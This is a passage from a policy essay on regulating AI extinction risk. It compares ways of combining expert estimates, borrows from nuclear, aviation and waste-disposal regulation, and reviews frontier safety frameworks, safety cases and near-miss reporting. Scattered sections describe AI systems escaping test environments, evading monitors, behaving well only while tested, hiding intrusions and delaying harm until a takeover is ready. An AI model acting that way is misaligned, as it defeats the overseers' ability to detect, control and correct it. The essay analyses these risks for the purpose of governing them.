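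Each rule has a reasonable justification. If one of the ten experts is right and the regulator has no idea which, the chance of extinction is the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean gives equal weight to a tenfold difference in either direction, which suits answers that differ by powers of ten. The median is the hardest for any one person to shift. The three most worried experts could raise their answers to 100% without changing it, though a regulator would probably want to know if three experts out of ten were certain of extinction.

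The arithmetic mean seems best for protecting the public because it allows for the possibility that the most worried experts are right, but it also lets any one member of the panel fail the developer. With ten members and a limit of one in 1,000, a single answer above 1% is enough, even if the other nine say zero. The geometric mean has the opposite problem. It multiplies the answers together, so a single answer of zero makes the result zero and the developer passes.

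The choice of members can matter as much as the choice of rule. The next table shows the effect of replacing the two least worried experts with two people who say 5%, or the two most worried with two people who say one in a million.

| Rule | Original panel | Two at 5% instead of the two lowest | Two at 1 in a million instead of the two highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.01%: pass | 0.55%: fail | 0.00055%: pass |
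| Geometric mean | 0.008%: pass | 0.14%: fail | 0.0008%: pass |
| Arithmetic mean | 2.6%: fail | 3.6%: fail | 0.11%: fail |
| 90th percentile (second-highest answer) | 5%: fail | 5%: fail | 0.1%: pass, exactly at the limit |

Two changes to the panel's membership reverse the result under both the median and the geometric mean, although nobody has changed their mind and there is no new evidence. A regulator who wanted more confidence than a middle estimate provides could require a high percentile of the panel's estimates to fall below the limit, but the developer that passed under the original panel's median would then fail.

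One expert can also decide a close result. In the middle column, the geometric mean is slightly above the limit. If the expert who said one in a million had said one in 30 million, the developer would have passed.

Drawing the panel by lot from a list of qualified people would stop either side from choosing it, but the result would still depend partly on luck. If 40% of the people on the list put the risk above the limit, they would be a majority on a panel of 11 about one time in four. With 101 members, this would happen about one time in 50, so a large panel is much better if the regulator can find enough qualified people.

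### Earthquake panels for reactors

Reactor regulators have had similar trouble with earthquakes. Strong earthquakes are rare in the eastern United States, so engineers cannot count how often the ground beneath a particular plant shakes violently. In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute each used experts to estimate that frequency. The two studies' mean estimates differed significantly at most eastern sites, while their medians were much closer. The NRC and two other sponsors asked Budnitz's committee for better methods, and it concluded that such differences came from how analysts used experts rather than from technical matters.

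In one earlier study, an expert assigned a 100% probability to earthquakes of the highest intensity on the scale throughout the northwestern United States. On a panel of five with equal weights, that opinion would count for a fifth of the result. Budnitz and colleagues warn that one extreme answer can outweigh all the others and produce a result that nobody considers representative, including the expert who gave that answer.

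Their solution was to ask a second question. Each expert first gives a personal estimate, after hearing the evidence for every view, and then estimates what the whole community of specialists would say if they had all seen the same evidence and joined the same discussions. The outlier might admit that only one specialist in 100 would agree with him, and the person running the panel could then give his opinion a weight of 1/100. At trial workshops, experts disagreed about which model of ground shaking was best but gave very similar weights to the range of models.

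This approach would help less with AI. If the regulator in the example gave the 20% answer a weight of 1/100 and split the remaining weight equally among the other answers, the mean would still be about 0.9%, nearly nine times the limit. The low weight would also be hard to justify. Budnitz and colleagues call people outliers only if they cannot support an extreme view with solid data or reasoning, and nobody has solid data on extinction from AI.

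Experts on AI might agree on how opinion is divided, but that would not show which side is right. It is also unclear whose opinion should count. Even for earthquakes, the NRC calls the informed community "a hypothetical construct", because its members are supposed to know all the data for a particular project. For AI, a regulator would first have to decide whether the community includes forecasters and philosophers or only people who build the systems.

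Budnitz and colleagues recommend written rules for choosing and removing panel members. They cite a Nevada study that required experts to consider every theory and allowed the removal of anyone who became an advocate for just one. This rule is sensible when the aim is to weigh competing models of the same geological fault. For AI, it might exclude both Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun, and the panel would then agree more closely only because the people who disagreed most were gone.

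The earthquake panels were workable partly because earthquakes leave evidence. Instruments record many small earthquakes, and geologists can date past movements of a fault. The panels' estimate is also used in designing the plant, so engineers who doubt it can make the building stronger, and regulators can correct it later. PreventionWeb's *New seismic model will refine hazard analysis at US nuclear plants* describes a new model that replaced those in use since the late 1980s. In March 2012 the NRC asked every American nuclear power plant to re-evaluate its earthquake hazard, according to the NRC's *Implications of Updated Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Estimates*.

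The NRC still relies on this kind of expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining and combining experts' probability estimates. Ake, Munson and colleagues (2018) updated the earthquake guidance. In *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities*, Xing and Morrow (2024) write that regulators often need expert judgement when data are sparse, uncertainty is great or an issue is too complex to model accurately. All three conditions apply to extinction from AI, which is a good reason to consult experts but does not make their estimates accurate.

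Even in this mature field, engineers disagree about which summary of the estimates to use. Hashemi, Elkhoraibi and Gregor criticise the current design method because its use of the mean annual probability of failure discourages owners from investigating a site more thoroughly. An owner might pay for extensive drilling and end up with much the same mean. If the method used a high percentile instead, the owner would get a lower figure when better data brought the extreme estimates closer to the middle. An AI regulator could likewise use a high percentile to reward developers for research that settles disagreements.

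### Nuclear waste over 10,000 years

In 1985 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set standards for burying nuclear waste that would remain dangerous for 10,000 years. The chance of releasing more than a set quantity over that time had to be below one in ten, and the chance of releasing more than ten times that quantity had to be below one in 1,000. The EPA accepted that nobody could prove compliance in the ordinary sense, so it asked for a "reasonable expectation" of compliance, based on the evidence before the regulator.

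The EPA used this standard in 1998 to certify a repository in a salt bed in New Mexico. The agency's rules allow an applicant to use expert judgement, but not in place of data that the applicant could reasonably collect. The Department of Energy, which runs the site, must apply for recertification every five years.

For a second proposed repository, at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the department had to assess a risk as small as Russell's limit. The rules let it ignore any event with less than a one in 10,000 chance of happening in 10,000 years, which is one in 100 million per year. In the mid-1990s, the department asked ten experts how likely it was that a volcano would break through the repository. The mean of their combined estimates was about 1.5 in 100 million per year, with a 90% range from about one in two billion to one in 20 million. Because the mean was slightly above the cutoff, the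 department had to include volcanoes in its safety analysis.

Experts can therefore estimate a probability of about one in 100 million per year that a regulator can use. But these experts had old volcanoes near the site to count and date, and their estimate determined only whether the department had to study volcanoes further. A panel estimating the risk of extinction from AI would have no comparable past events to count, and a regulator might use its estimate to decide whether a developer could risk everyone's life.

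An AI model may be only a few months old, whereas the New Mexico salt has been there for about 250 million years. The model might also behave well only while someone is testing it, which is not a concern with salt. A "reasonable expectation" standard would not require AI developers to provide impossible proof, but they would still need evidence to support the expectation.

The Yucca Mountain rules also show how a court can review a limit without judging the risk itself. In 2004 a federal appeals court struck down the EPA's 10,000-year cutoff for the site. Congress had told the EPA to follow the advice of the National Academy of Sciences, which had recommended looking much further ahead. The judges only had to compare the rule with the advice. Courts could review a limit for AI in a similar way if the law named a body whose advice the regulator had to follow.

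### Samples from Mars

There is a small chance that rocks brought back from Mars would contain something alive and harmful. In 2012 a study group advising the European Space Agency recommended that the probability of releasing even one unsterilised particle above a certain tiny size be below one in a million.

This target applies only to the failure of the sample container. Nobody knows whether Mars has life or whether that life could harm anything on Earth, but the target can be set and checked without guessing. Engineers can estimate the probability of failure by dropping prototypes from a height, testing the seals and combining the failure rates, much as reactor analysts do.

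An AI regulator could also set a limit for a step before the catastrophe, such as a system's escape from the computers on which its developer tests it. Such a step would be much easier to investigate than extinction. But the failure rate in tests would be a less reliable guide for a capable AI system than for a container of rocks, because the AI system might try to escape.

### Good enough to refuse permission

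The volcano estimate was so close to its cutoff that a small error could have changed the result. Supporters of a very strict limit on extinction risk from AI can argue that they do not have this problem, because most published estimates are so far above the limit that even a large error would be unlikely to change the result.

The superforecasters' median was about 5,000 times Russell's limit, so a developer would fail even if the forecasters had exaggerated the risk a thousandfold. In the ten-expert example, the developer fails Russell's limit under every rule with any of the three panels, and the closest result is 550 times the limit.

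The developer has to show that the risk is below one in 100 million, so a regulator can refuse permission without showing that it is above. If nobody can estimate the risk well, the developer has not met that requirement. Similarly, a drug company cannot get a medicine approved by pointing out that its trial was too small to detect side effects.

Expert estimates can justify rejecting an AI system but hardly ever approving one. If an expert panel's median estimate fell to one in a billion, the regulator would have little reason to believe it, because the chance that the experts had all missed something would be far greater. For now, a limit of one in 100 million that depended on expert estimates would amount to a ban on any system it covered. Some supporters of the limit would welcome a ban, but arguing for one openly would be more honest than setting a test that no developer can pass.

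Critics can also reply that the gap is less certain than it looks. The lowest published estimate is right at the limit, and the lowest figure from Freitas-Groff's reference classes is only 200 times higher. A factor of 5,000 is also small given that asking the public for odds changed their answers by a factor of a million, though experts are probably less sensitive to wording.

The argument also works only for very low limits. If the limit were one in 1,000 per year, the developer's compliance would depend on whose estimate the regulator accepted. The medians of both groups in the tournament would be within the limit, while Evan Hubinger's estimate of about 1% a year would be ten times over it.

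### Invented numbers

A strict limit also gives developers a reason to produce low estimates. If a company needs a figure below one in 100 million to sell a product worth billions, it will probably find an expert who provides one. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could use the uncertainty in risk estimates to get the results they want "with an added veneer of plausibility". They see a benefit in setting the limit first, because a company can then no longer look at its estimate and decide that the risk is acceptable. But this also gives the company a stronger reason to bias the estimate.

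Even people who want very low limits worry about using expert estimates to decide compliance. *Upper bounds on tolerable risk* argues that many people are far too comfortable with the probabilities of extinction now under discussion, but it also argues against regulation that asks for "fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments". It says abundant caution is more important than perfectly calibrated estimates.

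Several precautions would make the estimates harder to rig. The simplest is to stop the developer from choosing or paying the panel. Budnitz and colleagues suggest taking nominations from technical societies, government organisations and other experts. Touzet and colleagues would let developers model the risk but have independent experts audit the models. Regulators would then compare the results with a limit set beforehand. Regulators could also make their own estimates, as Koessler and colleagues suggest, though this would require a lot of expertise.

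Another precaution is to divide the question among several assessors, which makes it harder for any one of them to aim for a particular overall estimate. For a biological attack, Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different people about the idea for the weapon, getting the materials, growing the agent, preparing it for use and releasing it. But if the developer can influence all five people slightly, the effects multiply. If each person halves their estimate, the overall estimate falls by a factor of 32.

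Publishing the experts' reasoning would help other people find mistakes in it. Two experts' estimates might differ by a factor of 1,000 because one expert thinks a system could learn to evade its monitors. Researchers could test that claim if it were published, but not if they saw only the two estimates. Budnitz and colleagues also want outside reviewers to follow the work as it happens, because a flaw in how a panel was run is hard to fix once the report is finished.

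The regulator should also choose the rule for combining experts' answers before it sees them. In their earthquake guidance, Budnitz and colleagues instead criticise earlier studies for deciding on equal weights in advance, and they let the person running the panel depart from any formula. That freedom is useful when everyone wants the best estimate of an earthquake hazard, but it is more dangerous when a company stands to gain billions from a low answer, because whoever chooses the weights can decide whether the company complies. A regulator could fix one rule and also publish the results under several others, to show whether the verdict depended on the rule.

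Finally, regulators could score panel members on related questions that will be answered within a year or two. They might ask for the probability that an AI system will break into another company's computers during a test before the end of 2027, or that a developer will find a system disabling its own monitoring. Unlike after extinction, regulators could still penalize an inaccurate forecast after one of these events, so experts have a reason to answer honestly.

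Good scores would show that a person understands AI and handles ordinary probabilities well, but they would be much weaker evidence that the person can tell one in a million from one in 100 million. Using the scores might not change the panel's answer much either, because the most accurate forecasters in the tournament were about as worried about extinction as the least accurate.

Even with all these precautions, a panel's estimate would be too uncertain to decide compliance with a very low limit alone. Koessler and colleagues recommend that, until estimates improve, risk thresholds should inform decisions rather than determine them. An estimate too uncertain to show that a system is safe can still justify looking at it more closely. An estimate above the limit, for example, could oblige a developer to run more tests, bring in outside evaluators or notify a regulator with the power to stop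 the release.

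## Replacing the probability with requirements that can be checked

Regulators who cannot measure the probability of extinction can still check what an AI system can do, which safeguards surround it and how often it has got past them. Requirements based on these checks stand in for a limit on the probability, as a blood alcohol limit stands in for a limit on a driver's risk of crashing. They protect people only if meeting them reduces the danger.

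### What testing can show

The obvious substitute is to test a system many times and see whether anything goes wrong. Suppose it fails in each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that a clean record leaves plausible at 95% confidence, we set this equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

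When *p* is small, the solution is very close to 3/*n*. This is why the birdwatcher who saw no pelicans on 1,000 mornings could rule out a probability above about three in 1,000.

Showing that a failure happens less than once per billion hours takes about three billion hours of operation without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to fly that long. If one failure occurred, the required total would rise to about 4.7 billion hours.

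The same formula requires 300 million years without extinction for Russell's limit of one in 100 million per year. Running many copies of an AI system at once does not shorten this period, because the limit applies to the whole world, not to each copy.

Developers can test for events smaller than extinction, such as attempts to escape. If a system completes a million test tasks without trying to escape, the upper limit on its rate of attempts is about three per million tasks, at 95% confidence. If the public later gives the system a billion tasks a day, the test result is consistent with up to 3,000 escape attempts every day. This limit also assumes that the test tasks resemble real ones and that the system does not behave better when it detects a test.

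### How aviation handles software

Aviation has a limit of one in a billion and has had to face the problem of proving it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, sorts failures by severity. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives these figures for large aircraft:

| Failure | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight-hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
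| Major | Distress and possibly injuries among passengers | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the last figure comes from dividing a target for the whole aircraft among its possible failures. The target is fewer than one accident caused by aircraft systems in every 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, the limit for each is one in a billion hours. The 100 is an assumption, so the figure is partly a convention.

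The figures are also less binding than they look. The regulation, which the FAA revised in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable" but gives no number. The figure of one in a billion appears in guidance for manufacturers that choose to calculate the probability. The FAA accepts results up to three times higher as "on the order of" one in a billion. It generally considers a calculation alone insufficient because the inputs and methods are too uncertain, and it treats meeting the number as "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance.

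Aircraft manufacturers must also show that no single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. An engineer can check this by working out what would happen if each component failed on its own. The FAA does not require a probability where it thinks nobody can calculate one. For example, because evacuations vary so much, the FAA exempts some cabin safety equipment from the probability rules and requires particular design features instead.

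A pump can wear out, but software fails because it contains a mistake, which may stay hidden until an unusual combination of inputs triggers it. The FAA allows manufacturers to find mistakes in simple systems by exhaustive testing. For complex systems, it says this may be impossible because nobody can list all the states the system could be in. Manufacturers may instead use "development assurance", a disciplined process for writing and checking the software. The process must be stricter when a malfunction would do more harm.

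EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, the European counterpart of the American software guidance, describes a standard with three parts: objectives for each stage of the work, activities that would achieve those objectives, and evidence that the manufacturer has achieved them. For the most critical software, for example, tests have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. An inspector can check the test records to see whether the manufacturer did this. No one has to show that the software fails less than once in a billion hours.

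This approach has a good record, but a manufacturer can follow the process and still build something dangerous. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The software mostly did what its designers had specified, but their design was flawed because it let a single faulty sensor activate the software.

An AI regulator could copy the rule about single failures fairly directly. It could require that the failure of any one safeguard not allow a system to escape, and inspectors could test this by switching off each safeguard in turn and checking whether the others still contained the system. Copying the software process would be harder. Aviation engineers write down what a program should do and compare the code with it line by line, but an AI system's abilities come from training, so there is no such code to compare.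 An inspector could confirm that a developer had carried out every required test and review, but would learn much less about the finished system from this than an aviation inspector would.

### From a limit to a safeguard

Koessler and colleagues propose a way to limit risk without requiring anyone to prove that each system stays within the limit. A regulator or company first sets a risk threshold. It then builds a risk model, which traces how an AI system's capabilities could lead to harm, and uses it to work out which capabilities would push the risk over the threshold. Those become capability thresholds. When a system reaches one, the developer must add safeguards that the model predicts will bring the risk back below the risk threshold. Day-to-day decisions then depend on capability tests, which are much more reliable than risk estimates.

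Consider a biological attack, with invented numbers. The regulator decides that an AI system may add no more than one in 1,000 to the yearly probability of an attack that kills over a million people. The risk model assumes that ten groups a year seriously try to make a weapon, that half of them would use the system, and that one working weapon in ten would kill that many. Without help, each group succeeds one time in 1,000. If *q* is its chance of success with the system's help, the added risk is

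10 × 1/2 × (*q* − 0.001) × 1/10

This reaches the threshold when *q* is 0.003, so the system may at most triple a group's chance of success. Koessler and colleagues mention five stages of such an attack, from the idea to the release. If a group has to complete all five, and the system helps equally with each, it can raise the chance of completing each stage by about 25% before the overall chance triples. The capability threshold is therefore a 25% improvement at each stage, which the developer can measure by comparing volunteers who use the system with volunteers who have only the internet.

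Now suppose a new system improves each stage by 50%. A group's chance of success is then about 7.6 times higher than without help, and the added risk is about 3.3 in 1,000. To get back under the limit, the developer needs safeguards, such as filters and identity checks, that deny any help to at least 70% of the groups. Judgement enters at nearly every step:

| Step | Result in the example | What it rests on |
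|---|---|---|
| Set the limit | 1 in 1,000 per year | A value judgement |
| Choose the routes to harm | One route, with five stages | Judgement that no other route matters much |
| Fill in the risk model | Ten groups, half of them users, and so on | Mostly judgement, with some intelligence and laboratory data |
| Derive the capability threshold | 25% better at each stage | Arithmetic, plus judgement that the stages are alike |
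| Test the system | 50% better at each stage | Measurement, plus judgement that volunteers resemble terrorists |
| Choose and test the safeguards | At least 70% of groups stopped | Measurement, plus judgement that the testers are as cunning as real attackers |

The result depends heavily on the judgements. If 100 groups tried each year instead of ten, the capability threshold would fall from 25% to about 4%, which is too small for most trials to detect.

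Extinction makes the problem much worse. Suppose the regulator uses the same model to apply Russell's limit. If one working weapon in a million would kill everyone, the system may make each stage up to 25% more likely to succeed, the same threshold as before. If the figure is one in 10,000, the threshold falls to 0.4%, and if it is one in 100 million, the system may make each stage almost three times as likely to succeed. Nobody can measure which figure is right. The scheme still requires a guess about extinction, but at the beginning of the process instead of the end, where fewer people will notice it.

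Requirements that can be checked are still an improvement, because people can argue over the guess behind them once, in public, before a company has a finished product to sell. A developer with a new system then faces a test that two laboratories would score roughly the same way. This approach also exposes inconsistencies. For example, a company might find that its threshold for cyberattacks allows ten times as many expected deaths as its threshold for biological weapons.

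The scheme has a loophole. Koessler and colleagues accept that a company might keep a capability threshold that its estimates indicate is too lenient, because the capability is very useful or because the company has good reasons to distrust the estimates. This is sensible while estimates are poor, but a company can nearly always find reasons to distrust an inconvenient one. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to define the risk thresholds.

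They give a smaller role to a third kind of threshold, which is based on the computing power used for training. Computing power is a very imperfect guide to danger, but developers can measure it easily and predict it before training starts. They therefore recommend using it only as a first filter to pick out systems that deserve closer attention. The European Union's AI Act uses it this way, with a threshold of 10²⁵ calculations.

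### What laws and companies require now

No major AI law sets a tolerable probability of extinction. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest in form. It calls for "acceptance criteria" for each major risk, including loss of control. Signatories define tiers of risk, mainly by what a model can do, or justify some other criterion if tiers don't suit the risk. They may include probability estimates but don't have to, and they choose any figure themselves.

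Two American state laws define the harm by casualties or dollars of damage, but neither specifies how likely it may be. California's SB 53 covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, as legislators first passed it in 2025, set the threshold at 100 people or $1 billion, and later amendments brought it closer to California's law.

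SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing these risks, including risks from models they use only internally. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. Each company also writes its own framework, so it can make its promises harder to break by keeping them vague.

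In the same assessment, researchers at the non-profit SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria in late 2025. Meta scored 22% for setting a risk tolerance, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%. Nearly all the others scored below 10%. No company combined a severity with a probability, and none explained how it had chosen its tolerance or consulted the public about it.

| Document | The harm it defines | Tolerable probability |
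|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Major risks, in tiers set by each developer | None set |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | None |
| OpenAI's framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None |
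| xAI's framework | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, for misuse only | None |

Google DeepMind goes further and explicitly declines to set acceptance criteria for AI systems that pursue their own goals, because it regards its thresholds for them as exploratory. That is candid, but it means the criteria don't cover the danger that most concerns people who want a limit on extinction risk.

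Some capability thresholds are more precise. OpenAI's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is reached when a model produces the equivalent of a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps doing so for several months. OpenAI commits to halting further development at its most serious thresholds if safeguards are inadequate. An outsider with access to the company's records could tell whether a model had reached this threshold, but not how much danger humanity would then be in.

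Companies can also change thresholds they wrote themselves. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 omitted. Between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4, which scored above the draft's thresholds on hacking tests.

SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, as a comprehensive rewrite built around safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped its promise to pause development when safeguards are inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

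A risk report sets out a company's argument about how dangerous its systems are, so that outsiders can criticise it. In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic judged that there was a very low but not negligible risk of its models sabotaging its work and so contributing to a later catastrophe. Readers cannot tell whether that means one in 1,000 or one in 100 million.

The SaferAI scores have limits too. They measure what companies have promised in writing, so a careful company with a short document may score worse than a careless one with a long document. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third overall. But the finding that the frameworks give no probability does not depend on how they are scored. CFG found that in the other industries it studied, official and independent bodies repeatedly inspect products for compliance, whereas AI companies mostly govern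 themselves.

### Limits on smaller disasters

A regulator could turn the legal definitions into a limit on casualties, such as at most a one in 100 chance per year that AI causes an incident killing over 100 people. People could count the deaths, identify the cause and agree on whether such an incident had happened. Three such incidents in ten years would be strong evidence that developers had broken the limit. Showing that they had kept to it would take about 300 years without an incident, by the 3/*n* rule.

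Other industries offer little help in choosing the figure. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable probability ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. A British rule for transporting dangerous substances allows a probability of one in a million, which is 1,000 times higher than the one in a billion that a Swiss rule for tunnels and fixed installations classes as unacceptable. The rules cover different activities, but that hardly explains such a large gap.

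Low casualties so far may also be weak evidence about the risk of extinction. Suppose incidents that kill over 100 people happen once a century, and the probability of larger ones is inversely proportional to the number of deaths. The chance of one that kills eight billion is then about one in eight billion per year, well within Russell's limit. If the probability is instead inversely proportional to the square root of the number of deaths, that chance is about one in 900,000 per year, over 100 times the limit. A century of records would probably not be enough to tell which pattern is right.

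A takeover might not follow any such pattern. An AI system planning one would have good reason to harm nobody until it was ready, since a small attack would alert people to the danger. The years when the risk of extinction was highest might therefore pass without any AI casualties.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain has long required operators of oil platforms and nuclear plants to write safety cases. For AI, the developer usually argues that the system lacks the ability to do serious harm, that safeguards would stop it from doing harm, or that it is unlikely to try.

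The reviewer checks whether each claim follows from the evidence and whether the developer has answered the obvious objections. This approach suits AI better than a fixed list of tests, because developers can revise the argument as the technology changes. It also puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Russell wants.

But someone still has to say how safe is "safe enough". Otherwise two reviewers might agree on every fact in a safety case and disagree about whether to approve the system. Touzet and colleagues point out that a safety case cannot replace a risk model, because it does not aim to estimate how likely or severe a harm would be. They want risk models to supply the evidence for safety cases.

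Suppose a developer relies on monitoring, and its monitors catch 99 of 100 attacks that testers planned with the system's help. If the system tried to escape, and one undetected attempt were enough, its first attempt would have a 1% chance of succeeding. If escape led to extinction, the risk from that one attempt would be a million times what Russell would allow in a year. The developer's case is convincing only if the system probably would not try to escape, and the tests of the monitors provide no evidence about that.

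A safety case can therefore be persuasive even when the risk of extinction is high, if it omits a route to disaster or the system has misled its testers. Ord and colleagues' formula for flawed arguments also applies, so even an excellent case could rarely justify a probability near one in 100 million. Developers are also furthest behind on measures against loss of control, where the stakes are highest. Their median score for these measures in SaferAI's assessment was 6%.

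### Counting near misses

Near misses are more common than accidents, so they provide evidence sooner. Airlines and reactor operators report them for this reason. If *r* is the yearly number of near misses and *s* is the chance that a near miss turns into a catastrophe, the yearly risk is roughly *r* × *s*.

In July 2026, for example, a model that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Nobody died and people regained control, so it was probably only a "deviation", which is Stix and colleagues' term for events that do less damage than the American government's threshold for a national emergency. But a regulator would want to know about it, because a more capable system that did the same thing might be much harder to stop.

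A regulator could require developers to report every such intrusion and to suspend testing after, say, the second in a year. An inspector can check compliance using computer logs, and the victims can report intrusions independently. The regulator would need to define a reportable intrusion carefully. California's law counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone, so the Hugging Face intrusion would not have counted under that heading. The regulator would also have to decide whether an intrusion by 100 copies of the same model is one near miss or 100.

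Counting intrusions doesn't measure *s*, the chance that an intrusion leads to extinction. With five intrusions a year, the risk would be within Russell's limit only if *s* were below one in 500 million, which nobody can measure. *s* also probably rises as systems become more capable, so ten intrusions by a weak model may be less worrying than one by a strong model.

A low count of intrusions is also ambiguous. If the true average is one a year, a developer still has a 37% chance of having none in a given year. A developer that monitors its systems less closely will find fewer intrusions, and so will one whose systems have learned to hide them. Aviation has reduced the number of mistakes that go undetected by letting pilots report them in confidence, often without punishment. An AI regulator that suspended testing after every report would discourage honest reporting, so it might do better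 to punish concealment severely and treat prompt reports leniently.

The second problem is harder to solve. A system capable of taking over might cause no near misses at all, and its first serious escape could be irreversible, so a falling count of near misses is only a weak reason to relax. Near misses are most informative while systems are careless or not very capable, and a rising count is a good reason to slow down.

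### Reasonable precautions without a number

British safety law requires employers to reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An AI regulator could enforce this duty without the numerical limits that usually accompany it, and so would not have to settle on a probability. Its inspectors would ask which precautions exist, which ones the developer has taken and why it rejected the rest.

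This rule is easier to check than a probability because inspectors can compare developers with one another. If four companies keep their most capable systems off the open internet during tests and a fifth does not, the fifth would need to justify the difference. Koessler and colleagues report that critics find the rule vague and think it can encourage excessive caution and stifle innovation.

Where extinction is possible, the rule becomes extremely demanding. A precaution that lowers its probability by one in 100 million saves 80 lives in expectation. At $10 million a life, the developer should be willing to spend at least $800 million on it. The British test would require more, because it lets a developer refuse a precaution only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But even if the law doesn't state a probability, someone still has to estimate how much the precaution lowers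 the risk. A developer who thinks the reduction is one in a trillion would have to spend only about $80,000.

Without the upper limit in the British scheme, the rule can also be satisfied at any level of risk. If the best known precautions reduce the chance of extinction from 20% to 10%, and nobody can think of any more, then 10% is as low as reasonably practicable, and the rule allows developers to proceed even if 10% is too high.

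### Insurance and liability

Regulators could instead make developers pay for the harm they cause and require them to carry insurance. Insurers would then have a reason to study AI risks and charge careless companies more, which would push companies to be more careful. A regulator would only have to check that each company had a valid policy.

Relying on insurers can work well for moderate harms such as cyberattacks and fraud, where claims are frequent enough for insurers to learn from. It fails for extinction because nobody would be left to make a claim, so an insurer that cares only about profit should be willing to cover that risk for free.

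Even a disaster that humanity survived could be far too large for the company responsible to pay for. At $10 million a life, the death of everyone on Earth would be a loss of $80,000 trillion, and a company worth $1 trillion could cover one part in 80,000 of that. Any disaster that killed more than 100,000 people would bankrupt the same company, so liability gives it no extra reason to prevent deaths beyond that number.

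Courts could partly correct this by awarding extra damages after smaller accidents, in proportion to how much worse they might have been. If an intrusion did $1 million of damage but had a one in a million chance of killing everyone, the expected loss would be $80 billion. But a judge would need evidence for that probability, and would have to choose between the same conflicting experts as a regulator. A developer could also be fully insured and have no claims against it while still posing a 10% risk of extinction.

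### A ban until scientists agree

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that people could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. While the ban lasted, nobody would need to estimate the probability of extinction.

Inspectors would have to check that nobody was building such a system. They could look for large data centres, which use a great deal of electricity and are hard to hide, and check that training stayed within a limit on computing power. But better methods let developers achieve the same results with less computing. If the amount needed halved every year, a system that takes 10²⁷ calculations to train today would take about 6 × 10²⁵ in four years. A fixed limit would gradually stop working, and the risk could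 remain high even if inspectors found no violations. The risk could also remain high if a country refused to admit inspectors.

Scientific consensus is harder to check than electricity use. Someone would have to decide how many scientists must agree and which ones count, which raises the same difficulties as choosing a panel. Suppose 90% of them think the risk of extinction is negligible and the other 10% put it at one in ten. Most people would call that a consensus, yet the average estimate would still be 1%. The scientists might also all be wrong for the same reason, particularly if their knowledge came from systems much weaker than the one they were judging.

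A ban could also outlast the danger, as Bostrom fears, if a few respected researchers never accepted that superintelligence was safe. To avoid this, the ban's supporters could state in advance what evidence should persuade a reasonable sceptic, which would require them to decide how much risk is tolerable.
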